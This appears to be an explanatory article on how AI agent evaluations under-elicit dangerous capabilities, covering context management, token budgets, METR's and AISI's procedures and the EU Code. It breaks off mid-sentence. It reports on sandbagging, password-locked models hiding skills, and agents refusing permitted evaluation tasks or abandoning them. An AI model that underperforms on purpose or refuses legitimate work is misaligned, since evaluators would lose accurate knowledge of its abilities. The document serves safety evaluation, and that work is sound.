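# Eliciting dangerous capabilities in AI agent evaluations, and how context management changes the results

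## What an agent evaluation measures and why it can come out too low

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would make serious harm possible, such as breaking into a computer network without human help. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and so do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, an American non-profit research group. Many of the tests now involve agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, where the model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one.

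Evaluation results inform decisions about what a developer may do with a model. In an example protocol that METR published in March 2024, a model's score helps determine whether the developer may hold the model's weights at all (someone could steal them), use the model internally, deploy it, or build a stronger successor. The developer runs the tasks, combines the results into one number, adjusts that number for improvements that may come later, and compares it with a threshold. If the number is too high, the developer will spend money and accept delays to guard against a danger that isn't there, but a number that is too low can leave a real danger unguarded and give the developer no reason to look again.

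### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a simple loop that evaluators still use. At each step the model writes a thought in plain language and then an action, and the software returns the result of the action, called an observation.

In a small software task, for example, an agent might be told to repair a function in a Python package that counts the days between two dates. On its first turn, the model writes that it needs to see what goes wrong and runs the package's tests. The output shows that 40 tests pass and one, on a span that includes 29 February, is off by a day. On the second turn, the model prints the source file and gets 200 lines of code. On the third, it writes that the code assumes 365 days in every year, and it changes two lines. On the fourth, it runs the tests again and they all pass. On the fifth, it submits. A scoring script then runs a hidden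 set of tests on the package and records a 1 or a 0.

In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the agent receives an observation oₜ at step t and chooses an action aₜ on the basis of the context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

which is everything that has happened so far. A thought is an extra kind of action that changes nothing in the outside world and only adds text to the context. The model has no other record of the task. On turn four it "knows" about the edit only because the text of turn three is in its prompt.

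The scaffold is the software that runs this loop, supplies the tools and builds each prompt. Small choices in it can affect an agent's performance a good deal. In a study of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, METR (2024) adapted an off-the-shelf version of ReAct and had to add code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that hang. Without that code, the agents performed very poorly. In the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues deliberately gave their question-answering agent a weak Wikipedia search tool, which returned five sentences of a page if the agent named the page correctly. They labelled a sample of failed runs by hand and found that 23% had failed because a search returned nothing useful. With a better search tool, some of those runs might have succeeded without any change to the model.

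### Context, tokens and turns

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read in one call; 200,000 is a common size. The token budget is the total number of tokens an agent may use on one attempt before the scaffold stops it.

An agent's history can outgrow the window quickly. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, uses the example of a research agent that has to read eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each. The articles alone come to roughly 329,000 tokens. There is also a subtler problem, which the guide refers to as context rot: models recall information less accurately as the window fills, well before it is full. Scaffolds therefore apply rules for what the model sees at each step, its working context. The common ones are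 these:

- Truncation cuts off text that is too long, such as the middle of a command's output.
- Observation masking replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder and keeps the agent's reasoning and actions.
- Compaction replaces earlier turns with a summary that a model writes.
- External memory consists of notes that the agent stores outside the working context and can read back later.
- Sub-agents are further model instances that do part of the work in contexts of their own and return only their results.

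Each rule can discard useful information. In the date example, masking the source file does little harm, since the agent can print it again. Leaving failed repairs out of a summary is worse, because the agent may try them again.

These rules also change how far a token budget goes. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens (thought, command and output together) and that the scaffold sends the whole history at every call. After 100 turns the context holds 200,000 tokens. The total use is far larger, because call number k handles 2,000 × k tokens:

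2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 100 × 101 / 2 = 10,100,000.

The text of the first turn counts a hundred times in that sum. Total use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the budget would allow only 41 more turns, even if the context window were large enough.

If the scaffold caps the working context at 50,000 tokens by dropping the oldest text, the first 25 turns still use 650,000 tokens, but each later turn uses only 50,000. The remaining 9.45 million tokens are enough for another 189 turns. Compaction can allow even more turns. If a model rewrites the context as a 10,000-token summary each time it reaches 50,000, the average call is smaller, which saves more tokens than writing the summaries uses.

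| Context rule | Turns from 10.1 million tokens | Turns from 20.2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history at every call | 100 | 141 (needs a window above 200,000) |
| Oldest text dropped above 50,000 | 214 | 416 |
| Summary of 10,000 at every 50,000 | about 300 | about 600 |

More turns may not lead to more solved tasks, since an agent with a shortened history can spend them going in circles. But if an evaluator fixes the token budget without specifying how context is managed, the number of turns the agent can take may vary, in this example by a factor of three.

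How tokens are counted also affects how many turns a token budget allows. METR gave its 2024 agents 500,000 tokens per task, and in its plot of success against tokens, it counted the full prompt again at every step. By that count, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn runs out on its 22nd turn. If each token counted only once, the budget would last 250 turns. The difference in cost is smaller, because providers can store the part of the prompt that the model has already processed and reuse it cheaply. In its example protocol, METR tells evaluators to assume such savings when they calculate the cost of a run, and to allow at least twice what the human labour for the task would cost.

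### The score and the elicitation gap

A reported score is then a function of at least five things:

S = S(m, f, r, B, g),

where m is the model, f the scaffold, r the context rules, B the token budget and g the scoring rule. The scoring rule settles what counts as success and how many answers the agent may submit. A further choice, which belongs with it, is whether the agent learns during the attempt that an answer was right (oracle feedback). Headlines tend to report S as if it depended on m alone. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, compare the usual practice of one try on a modest budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

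Elicitation is the work, after training, of bringing out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the methods: better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, picking the best of several candidate answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Additional training on examples of the task (fine-tuning) is another. How much of this matters for risk depends on who might do it. AISI relates a model's capability to the skill, knowledge and computing resources of different malicious actors, and that suggests a definition. Let X be the set of setups open to a stated actor, where a setup x covers everything in the function above except the model. The elicited capability of the model for that actor is the best score over those setups,

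C(m) = max S(m, x), for x in X,

and the elicitation gap is C(m) − S(m, x₀), where x₀ is the setup that the evaluator used.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs a basic scaffold with a budget of 1 million tokens, and the model solves 20% of the tasks. A criminal group with ordinary paid access could afford 10 million tokens per task and would reach 35%. A state that had stolen the weights could also fine-tune the model and would reach 50%. The evaluation's elicitation gap is 15 percentage points for the group and 30 for the state, so the gap is defined only relative to a specific actor.

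The scoring rule has to match the actor's situation. If it could be chosen freely, the maximum would always come from the most lenient rule. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked has something close to oracle feedback, but someone whose product needs weeks of laboratory testing does not. The gap can also be negative if the evaluator uses more resources than the actor ever could.

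Evaluators cannot search the whole of X, so in practice their estimates approach C(m) from below. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend that evaluators use the best available enhancements, treat the measured dangerous capability as a lower bound, and consider a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin below the level they regard as dangerous.

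### Why success and failure are not equally informative

If an agent breaks into the test network, the model can do that task in that setup, and so can any actor who is able to rebuild the setup. It doesn't matter whether the scaffold was clumsy or the budget small. (The success does have to be genuine, and an agent that finds a leaked answer has not shown the skill.)

A failed run shows much less than a successful one. By itself, it shows only that this setup did not succeed on this occasion. The model may lack the skill, but it is also possible that the agent ran out of tokens on its 22nd turn, truncation removed the one line of output that identified the error, or a tool crashed. A spurious failure is one whose cause is easy to fix and reveals little about what the model can do.

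METR reports that success on a task can vary a lot between repeated runs, even with identical agents and prompts. If an agent fails a task five times out of five, a true success rate of 45% is still just compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. An attacker can often try again, and with a success rate of only 20% per attempt, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

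A failed run is some evidence that a model lacks a capability, and that evidence gets stronger with each rival explanation the evaluator rules out, for instance by reading the record of the run, repairing the tools, or raising the budget until the score stops climbing. McFadyen and colleagues point out that an apparent plateau can come from a cap on turns or a time limit, but also that longer runs sometimes do make performance worse. An evaluator can hope to defend only the limited claim that an actor with the same resources as the evaluator would probably not get this model to do this task.

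### Time horizon

Scores on different sets of tasks are hard to compare, so many agent evaluations report a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it measures new models. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

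The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's results also vary among tasks of similar length, so the horizon isn't a sharp cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

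A time horizon, like any other score, depends on the setup. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small separate set of tasks, limits tokens and time, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Errors at this stage can grow when success rates are converted to hours, which is easiest to see in the simpler formula of the 2024 protocol. METR sorted tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below, added up the success rates across the levels to get L, and set the horizon at 4ᴸ/60 hours. One of the protocol's made-up profiles has success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero above them, so L is 3.34 and the horizon is 1.7 hours. If faults in the scaffold took ten points off each of the four levels above the easiest, L would fall to 2.94 and the horizon to just under one hour. METR thought a substantial risk of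 catastrophe (above 0.1%) was unlikely for horizons below one hour, whichever of the four decisions the developer faced. Frontier models passed one hour long ago, but a modest, uniform loss of success could also move a model from above to below any other threshold.

### Estimates of what elicitation adds

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results on techniques that improve a model after it has been trained. They estimated that most of these techniques raised benchmark scores as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would have, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. They ran no experiments themselves, and they cautioned that measuring gains in training compute works badly for agent scaffolds, because a model without tools cannot attempt most agent tasks.

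METR ran agents on 195 tasks and found that the improvement depended heavily on the starting model. The pretrained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet tuned to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold. The tuned version from June 2023 solved 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added more tools, revised the prompts, and had a second model pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has tuned a model competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The 5% baseline is probably too low, because the team spent only a day or two on prompts for the untuned model.

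Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated what developers gained by training models to reason at length before answering, and by letting them do so. It expressed this gain in the 2023 unit, as a multiple of training compute. On mathematics and science questions, the gain was equivalent to using roughly ten times the training compute, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. Epoch AI considers these figures highly uncertain, and they apply only loosely to agents because they come from exam-style questions.

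The most direct recent measurements concern the token budget. In an AISI study, McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets well beyond those that evaluators usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On two software benchmarks and a medical one, the average gain was at most slightly over one point. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Still, the results suggest that a budget large enough for one generation of models may be too small for the next. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas the newer models in the AISI study mostly kept improving on FrontierMath at budgets where the two oldest had levelled off.

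## Written procedures for elicitation: METR, the UK institute and the EU code

An evaluator can keep improving an agent's setup until the budget runs out, so a written procedure has to specify when to stop and how to treat the remaining failures. METR wrote a detailed procedure in 2024 to accompany its example protocol. METR wanted the test score to represent what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work first.

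METR had several reasons for testing what a model could do with further improvement, not only what it can do as it stands. A thief or an employee with access to the weights could fine-tune the model, and the users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying skill. This is less likely to succeed if the evaluator is trying to raise the score.

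METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", based on its experience of which failures had been easy to fix. It had not yet run a full evaluation by these rules, and it had not tested whether its categories of failure are natural groups or behave as it expected. This caveat matters because the final score depends heavily on the categories.

### From basic elicitation to the test set

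The procedure first sets a minimum standard, which requires the evaluator to train the model at least a little to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. The agent also needs a command line, room to reason before it acts, and some way to manage tasks that exceed the context window. METR supplied simple agents but expected AI developers to have significantly better ones, with improvements that included better context management. A new model should also be no worse than earlier generations at basics such as using a tool's expected format. If the evaluator has several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds, it should use the strongest, or justify running only some of them.

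The evaluator then works on a development set, which is a group of tasks kept separate from the final test. It runs the agent, finds the most important causes of failure, addresses them, and runs the agent again. Before moving on, it must fix or work around every spurious failure. It must also address all the major types of failure, or only the five most important if new types keep appearing in their place. Without that exception, a team might never finish. In its companion protocol, METR wanted a small team to be able to complete the whole evaluation in about a month, on a budget of a few million dollars.

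The evaluator runs the agent on the test set only after that. Some failures will appear there too, and the type of failure determines what the evaluator may do about it.

### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

METR counts a failure as spurious if a bug fix, a small amount of training or a modest change to the scaffold would remove it, and if the same fix would work on almost any set of tasks. Bugs always count as spurious. So do refusals on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably remove, and giving up with most of the token budget unused. At test time, the evaluator may fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

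A real failure, such as incorrect reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try in good faith to reduce such failures on the development set, but any that appear on the test set still count as failures.

Trade-offs fall between these two kinds of failure. They are easy to correct for the task at hand, but the correction may hurt performance on other tasks. For instance, an agent that checks every step very carefully may run out of tokens, but an instruction to hurry could make it careless elsewhere. METR lets the evaluator either fix trade-offs at test time, as if they were spurious failures, or work on at least the five most important types during development and count the rest as failures.

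Telling spurious failures from real ones takes judgement, and METR offers some tests for bad habits in a model's behaviour. A habit is spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and the errors mostly go in the same direction. For example, an agent that always underestimates how many tokens a plan will use has a spurious habit, but one that sometimes guesses too high and sometimes too low is bad at estimating, which is a real failure. METR treats missing knowledge similarly. Not knowing today's date is a spurious problem because one line in every prompt would solve it, but lacking a hint that helps with only one task is a real limitation.

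### Where context handling falls

Problems with context turn up in all of METR's categories:

| What went wrong | Category | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold cut off the task instructions or garbled the record of past actions | Spurious | Fix, patch or credit |
| A wrongly set token limit stopped the run | Spurious | Fix, patch or credit |
| A summary written by the model omitted something important | Trade-off | Evaluator's choice |
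| A summary was so long that the agent ran out of context | Trade-off | Evaluator's choice |
| Truncation made an important detail less obvious | Trade-off | Evaluator's choice |
| The model struggled to use information from earlier in its context | Real | Failure stands |
| The agent could not compress what it needed from a long task into the window | Real | Failure stands |

The row on omitted information and the last row can describe the same run. Suppose an agent is 300 turns into a break-in exercise and needs a password it saw on turn 12, but its latest summary omits it. The failure is a trade-off if an instruction to keep all passwords would have saved the run, but real if the agent needed hundreds of such details, more than any sufficiently short summary could have held. The trajectory may show only that the password was missing. An evaluator could find out more by restoring the password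 and continuing from there, or by rerunning the task with a notes file, but METR doesn't require this.

A failure that METR classes as "real" can also come from the scaffold, because the category includes cases in which better tools would help but would take a lot of work to find or build. An agent that fails because its history won't compress into the context window might therefore succeed with a larger window or a good external memory, with no change to the model.

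Most losses from summarising and truncating context count as trade-offs, where METR leaves the decision to the evaluator. So two teams could read the same transcripts, follow the same rules and report quite different scores.

### An invented example

Suppose that an evaluator runs an agent once on each of 20 test tasks. The agent solves 8. Of the 12 failures, the evaluator classes 5 as spurious, 3 as trade-offs and 4 as real. (All of these numbers are made up.)

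| How the evaluator counts | Tasks counted as solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs as they happened | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Spurious failures credited | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Spurious failures and trade-offs credited | 16 of 20 | 80% |

If a developer has promised extra protections at 60%, the choice of row decides whether they apply.

The raw 40% is too low for this purpose, since an attacker with working tools wouldn't suffer from the evaluator's bugs. But 65% could easily be too high, because it assumes that the agent would have solved every faulty task once the fault was gone. If a tool crashes on turn 5, the evaluator can't see what would have gone wrong on turn 50. The other runs give a rough idea of the size of the error. The agent succeeded in 8 of the 15 runs without a spurious fault, or 53%. If the five faulty runs succeeded at the same rate after a repair, about 2.7 of them would succeed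 and the total score would be 53%. Setting the trade-offs aside as well leaves 8 successes in 12 runs, or 67%, compared with 80% if the evaluator credits both the faulty runs and the trade-offs. Even these estimates may be too high, because the tasks with faults are probably harder than average. Harder tasks tend to produce longer runs, which give faults more chances to occur.

The best figure for the decision is therefore the score after the evaluator has fixed the spurious faults and rerun those tasks. Until then, 65% can serve as an upper bound on that score. If the threshold is 85%, the evaluator can skip the reruns, because even the upper bound falls short. If the threshold is 60%, it should either rerun the tasks or treat the model as above the threshold.

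Whether the evaluator should also fix the trade-offs depends on the threat they are worried about. A criminal group that attacks one kind of system only needs a fix that works on that kind, and won't care if the agent gets worse at everything else, so it can remove a trade-off about as easily as a bug. Leaving trade-offs in place makes more sense if the danger comes from a general-purpose agent that has to handle unpredictable situations.

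Rerunning only failed runs biases scores upward. An evaluator who finds an excuse in every failed transcript is in effect giving the agent two attempts at each task. METR accepts overestimates much more readily than underestimates. In its view, evaluators should never use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, and a significantly lower score afterwards is evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. METR is stricter about successes that seem spurious, and allows evaluators to alter and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug or a new human baseline shows that the task has become significantly easier.

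That preference fits the purpose of the companion protocol, which METR meant as a conservative early warning. When a score crosses the threshold, METR thinks the right response will often be to pause and build better evaluations before spending heavily on protection. A false alarm then does less harm than if expensive measures followed at once. But developers who also add a safety margin for later elicitation should avoid counting the same gap twice. If the evaluator has already adjusted the score for refusals and broken tools, the margin only has to cover further improvements.

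The score is also uncertain because of chance. If a model succeeds on 8 of 20 tasks, each run once, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 64%. When a developer's safety case requires 95% confidence and the interval includes the threshold, METR's rule is to rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, with a statistical correction for stopping early. The alternative is to treat the model as above the threshold. More runs can't show whether these 20 tasks are a good sample of what an attacker would need to do.

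### Red flags and the final declaration

METR also lists patterns that should make evaluators suspicious of their results. Success rates should fall smoothly from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. Failures on easy tasks point to poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may mean the agent can guess the answer. Scores that vary widely across repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest a crash, an ambiguous instruction or a lucky guess. If the agent scores much better on the development set than on the test set, the team may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks, and METR suggests trying a less tailored version.

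As a further check, the evaluator applies the whole procedure to a reference model, such as GPT-4, and sees whether the score is reasonable. METR hadn't yet supplied an expected score. It also proposed an optional test using a model trained to hide its skills until it receives a password.

The evaluator then writes a report. Someone reads every test run that scored below the maximum and describes why the agent failed. An outside reviewer can compare those descriptions with the transcripts and check, for example, whether the team tried to fix a recurring real failure during development.

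Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, that they don't expect another team to improve significantly on their test score, and that any safety margin is large enough. METR recognised that nobody can rule out every possible improvement. If another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. Evaluators only have to declare that no known approach would predictably produce one.

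A declaration about what a team knows has an obvious weakness, because a team that knows less can sign it more easily. METR's remedy is to check the declaration afterwards, by having another team try to raise the score or by comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve. The set of known approaches also changes over time. After McFadyen and colleagues' results on larger token budgets, an evaluator who tested a recent model on hard mathematics with a modest budget could hardly sign honestly.

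### The UK institute's checklist

METR's procedure is meant to produce one defensible score for one model. The checklist that AISI summarised in July 2025 focuses more on elicitation as a series of experiments, in which researchers want to know whether a technique helps and whether colleagues can rely on the answer. Researchers choose a baseline and the type of analysis, and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They report negative results along with positive ones, so that nobody repeats a failed idea. They also find and fix egregious failures, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still evolving.

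A baseline is particularly useful for evaluating context management. If an agent scores 45% with compaction, the evaluator can't tell how compaction affected the score without also running the same model, with the same tools and budget, under a different context management rule.

AISI also uses separate tasks for tuning and testing. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that using the same tasks for both can make a model look more capable than it is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It suggests setting aside two to five items for first experiments, using 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. It also advises evaluators to record which settings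 they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final ones.

These proportions would be hard to apply to agent evaluations. With 20 tasks, only four to six would be left for the final score, and each would change it by 17 to 25 percentage points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of items usually matters more. Its guide doesn't cover agent evaluations, although the Network thinks many of the practices carry over. METR had suggested a simpler split, using its public tasks for development and its private ones for the test.

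AISI differs from METR most clearly in how it models an attacker. METR tells evaluators to use the strongest version of the agent they have. When the concern is an inexperienced person, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with such users, because expert prompts would overstate the danger. For a motivated and well-resourced actor, it would use more specialised elicitation. In the same early account, it conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the limit of what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

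### What turned up in 6,390 transcripts

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) released in October 2025, shows how much can go wrong in an evaluation whose scores look normal. Researchers ran each of nine models ten times on each of 71 private cybersecurity tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, in a computer system, and it could submit unlimited guesses. The models came from two developers, which the study calls A and B, and were released between February 2024 and May 2025.

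At each step, the scaffold sent the model all earlier messages but not its earlier reasoning. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window. The scaffold did not compact the context, and METR would class a failure caused by the lack of truncation as a trade-off.

People read only a sample of failed transcripts, from ten tasks. The researchers used programs to measure the length and make-up of all 6,390 transcripts, and had a language model scan messages from a smaller selection for signs of refusal or resignation. METR's rule that somebody should read every failed run is hard to follow at this scale, since many transcripts exceeded 10,000 words.

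The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. Behind the scores, the researchers found several kinds of trouble:

- Model B4 refused outright in about 30% of its attempts. These transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the refusal through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.
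- Model B5 refused in about 10% of its attempts, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.
- A1, B2 and B3 often stopped trying. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, and then made no more tool calls.
- B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold required one every time. After each message without a tool call, the scaffold inserted a prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the context.
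- Two reasoning models from developer A hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to high.

The AI Security Institute's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes the 10% refusal rate and the 30% rate of policy warnings to two different agents, whereas the full study attributes both to B5. The shorter account also reports that two agents called tools less than half the time.

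Most of these failures would be spurious under METR's scheme, whose examples include ethical refusals and giving up early. One of the study's own definitions of a transcript issue is a failure that slightly more elicitation would remove. But crediting spurious failures is risky. Counting B4's refusals as successes would give it credit for tasks it never attempted, possibly including some at expert level. The AI Security Institute concluded only that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve them. It thought B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, but it didn't fix the faults and rerun the tasks, so the study gives no estimate of the difference.

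The effect of the refusals on B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of a refusal, B4 would refuse all ten attempts at a task about six times in a million, and a score based on the best of ten attempts would barely change. But there are signs that the refusals clustered on particular tasks. In a set of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 barely used Python or the command line on seven, and extra attempts at tasks like those would have helped very little.

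Checking for such problems is fairly cheap. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one type of statement cost about £30, so at that rate scanning all 6,390 would have cost at most around £2,100 per type of statement. The researchers only spot-checked the scanner's output, though they would have preferred proper statistical validation. The AI Security Institute has since released an open-source tool for this work and describes it in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

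### What the EU code requires

Evaluators can choose whether to follow METR's and AISI's advice. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most advanced models, and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way to meet them. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, call the Code voluntary. They wrote the chapter assuming it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

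The Act's duties are binding, and the Code's detailed terms are a way to show compliance with them. Developers can choose another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The overview dates the rules from 2 August 2025 and their enforcement from 2 August 2026, when the European Commission could begin to request information, demand access to models or order recalls. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as the default and most straightforward route to compliance, though Meta declined to sign it.

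Signatories promise to use at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation in their full risk assessments, and to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of the relevant misuse actors, so the standard, like the elicitation gap, depends on the actor. It must also match how they expect people to use the model, such as by using equivalent scaffolding or tools. A developer that plans to sell a coding agent with compaction and long-term memory would be unlikely to meet this condition by testing the model in a bare loop.

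The Code also suggests 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. It says teams need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find and fix bugs or refusals that could artificially lower the results. Fixing these problems is similar to METR's treatment of spurious failures. Teams should also have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless they can't find any despite an early search, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

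That last exemption requires, among other things, that the model score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If weak elicitation lowered the new model's scores, the developer might avoid outside testing of a model whose scores were wrong. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to run the benchmarks under the same measure as their other evaluations, allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has grown.

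The Code's appendix on evaluations sets no token budget, number of attempts or rule for context management. It has no equivalent of METR's trade-offs, so signatories have to decide for themselves how to count a run that failed because of a poor summary. It also sets no test for whether a team has minimised under-elicitation. "State of the art" means something beyond best practice and will change as techniques improve, but a developer and a regulator could disagree about what it requires at any given time. The elicitation terms also don't apply to the lighter tests that signatories run at intervals over a model's life. Those tests help determine when a fuller assessment takes place, so an error in them could delay it.

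### NIST's guidance and the companies' own frameworks

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluation of language models and agents, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). The guide describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST invited comments until 31 March, including on which practices are established and which are still emerging. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still referring evaluators to the initial draft.

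The network builds on that draft when it discusses comparability, separating scoring from elicitation, which evaluators often try to standardise together. Evaluators should always score different models' outputs by the same criteria, but they needn't always use the same prompts and settings to produce those outputs. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits one model but confuses another gives a poor estimate of what the second can do. The same reasoning applies to context rules. Giving every model an identical summary prompt may leave some of them badly under-elicited, even if it looks fair.

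OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each write their own framework for managing severe risks from their models, and can revise it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed the versions current in November 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025); Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025); and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025). Anthropic has since rewritten its policy as version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). A company that signs the EU code must keep its framework up to date and record how and why it changed each version, but the framework only has to describe the company's methods of assessing risk at a high level.

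To learn what developers actually do, a reader has to look at the results they publish with each model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the elicitation terms of the Code. The practices it recorded include setting flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and, in weapons-related tests, giving a model credit if any of five attempts succeeds. Each practice can raise a score considerably, so results from two companies aren't comparable unless both disclose them.

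In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. They found very little about why the developers chose particular tests or whether they had run others and left them out. They propose pre-registration, which is common in medicine and psychology. Evaluators write down their goals, design and plan before the main work begins, and later explain any departures. For an agent evaluation, the plan could fix the scaffold, the context rule, the token budget and the treatment of each kind of failure before anyone has seen a test score. The evaluator in the invented example would then have had to choose between 40%, 65% and 80% in advance. A developer could still register a weak scaffold, but an outside expert could at least object to it before the developer relied on the result.

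## Software tasks: hiding old tool output compared with summarising it

A pre-registered plan can fix the context rule, but the evaluator still has to choose one. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared keeping the full history, hiding old tool output, and summarising older turns. The team, mostly from the software company JetBrains, tested five model configurations in SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold for programming agents, with a limit of 250 turns per task.

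The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An agent edits the code, and hidden tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, based on an audit it had done. The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of 138 frequently failed problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

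Comparing context rules within one model avoids some of this trouble, because the same flawed tests apply to every rule. But a model that memorised a fix during training needs its context less, so the benchmark may understate how much a context rule lowers performance.

### The two rules as procedures

Each turn Tᵢ consists of the model's reasoning rᵢ, its action aᵢ and the resulting observation oᵢ. If the full history is kept, the model's input at turn t contains the system prompt, the task and every turn from T₁ to Tₜ₋₁.

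Observation masking keeps all the reasoning and actions, but replaces each observation oᵢ with

oᵢ′ = pᵢ if i < t − M, and oᵢ′ = oᵢ if i ≥ t − M,

where pᵢ is a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity" and M is the number of recent outputs to keep. Lindenbauer and colleagues set M to 10. On turn 31, the model therefore sees its own reasoning and commands from all 30 earlier turns, but only the outputs of turns 21 to 30.

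Summarising has a second parameter, N, the number of turns to fold in at once. The scaffold waits until N + M turns have built up since the last summary. With N = 21 and M = 10, that is 31 turns. A model then writes a new summary from the previous one and all but the last ten turns,

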